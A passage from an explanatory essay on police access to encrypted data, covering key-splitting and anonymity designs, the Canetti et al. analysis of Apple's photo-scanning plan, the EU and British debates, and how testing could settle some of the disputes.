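Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler (2019), in *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner*, try to make mass surveillance impractical. Each phone secretly selects other people's phones at random as its delegates. To unlock a seized phone, police must get custodians to reveal its delegates, then find enough of those phones and get a signature from each. If one unlocking took 60 hours of police work, 100,000 would take 6 million hours, and many members of the public would know about the unlockings.

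Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler assume that the phone's security chip works, that the manufacturer does not sabotage it, and that at least one custodian is honest. They oppose laws that require exceptional access, but acknowledge that governments could use research like theirs as cover for such laws. The city could adopt a similar rule for its custodians, but a technician who copies frames from the detector would avoid any cost the rule imposes.

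*SELDOM*, a recent design by Wagner, Matzutt and Henze (2026), is an anonymity network in which a consortium can reveal a suspect's identity. A ledger publishes every request after a delay, and users who see a pattern of abuse can leave the network. Residents who see such a pattern in the city's log don't have that option, because they can't stop using the streets. The design also requires users to trust the consortium as a whole.

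A sound proof of such a design doesn't settle whether people should use it. In *Analyzing Cryptography in Context*, Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk re-examine Apple's 2021 plan to scan photos. Few people questioned the plan's security proofs, but critics objected that users had no way to detect abuse. By modelling the surrounding system as well, Canetti and colleagues found a leak that they believe nobody had publicly discussed. If Apple stored the photos with a method that encrypts identical files identically, it could identify users whose number of matches was still below the threshold.

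### The European and British debates

In April 2025, the European Commission announced a "Technology Roadmap on encryption" to find ways for police to read encrypted data lawfully while protecting cybersecurity and fundamental rights. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes its plan to enable more effective law enforcement access*, the plan did not announce a law to break encryption, and the roadmap's target date is the second quarter of 2026.

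CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, quoted a colleague who paraphrased the plan as a roadmap for "a square that is also round". In October 2025, CERT.at said the police side's report was well argued but contained no concrete solutions. Abelson and colleagues made the same complaint ten years earlier, when they asked governments for technical requirements that outsiders could analyse.

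The British government compares access to data with a judge's power to authorise the search of a home, a parcel or a car. It says, in a statement quoted by Martin, that its powers have strict safeguards and that it never has direct access to a company's systems. Unlike the search of one home, however, access to one person's data can require a change to the security that protects everyone else.

The EU is also negotiating a law on detecting child sexual abuse material. *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), an open letter that had 594 signatories on 1 December, argues that inspecting messages before encryption or after decryption defeats the purpose of end-to-end encryption. The city's detector also works on readable data, so the same objection applies to a promise that nobody can read anything without a quorum. The signatories want courts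 to limit scanning to identified suspects. TechRadar's *Chat Control* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, which works against such material, considers that limit a mistake given the scale of the problem.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

A city could test whether split keys are too slow for police work by timing unannounced requests to its custodians over a year, including at night. Independent testers could also measure how often a detector wrongly flags innocent people.

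Estimating how often gates have serious flaws would take many more tests. If experts examined ten systems and found no serious flaws, up to 26 per cent of such systems could still have one, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to below 1 per cent would take about 300 clean results, assuming the experts never miss a serious flaw. A clean audit of one city's system would be weak evidence against the critics' argument from complexity, but finding serious flaws in most of the first ten systems would strongly support it.

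Abuse is harder to count, because the cases that matter most go undetected. Tests also can't show what a future government will order a supplier to do, or how many solved crimes would justify a small risk that someone copies the whole archive. Residents and their representatives have to decide that tradeoff, and they may reasonably disagree even if they accept the same measurements.
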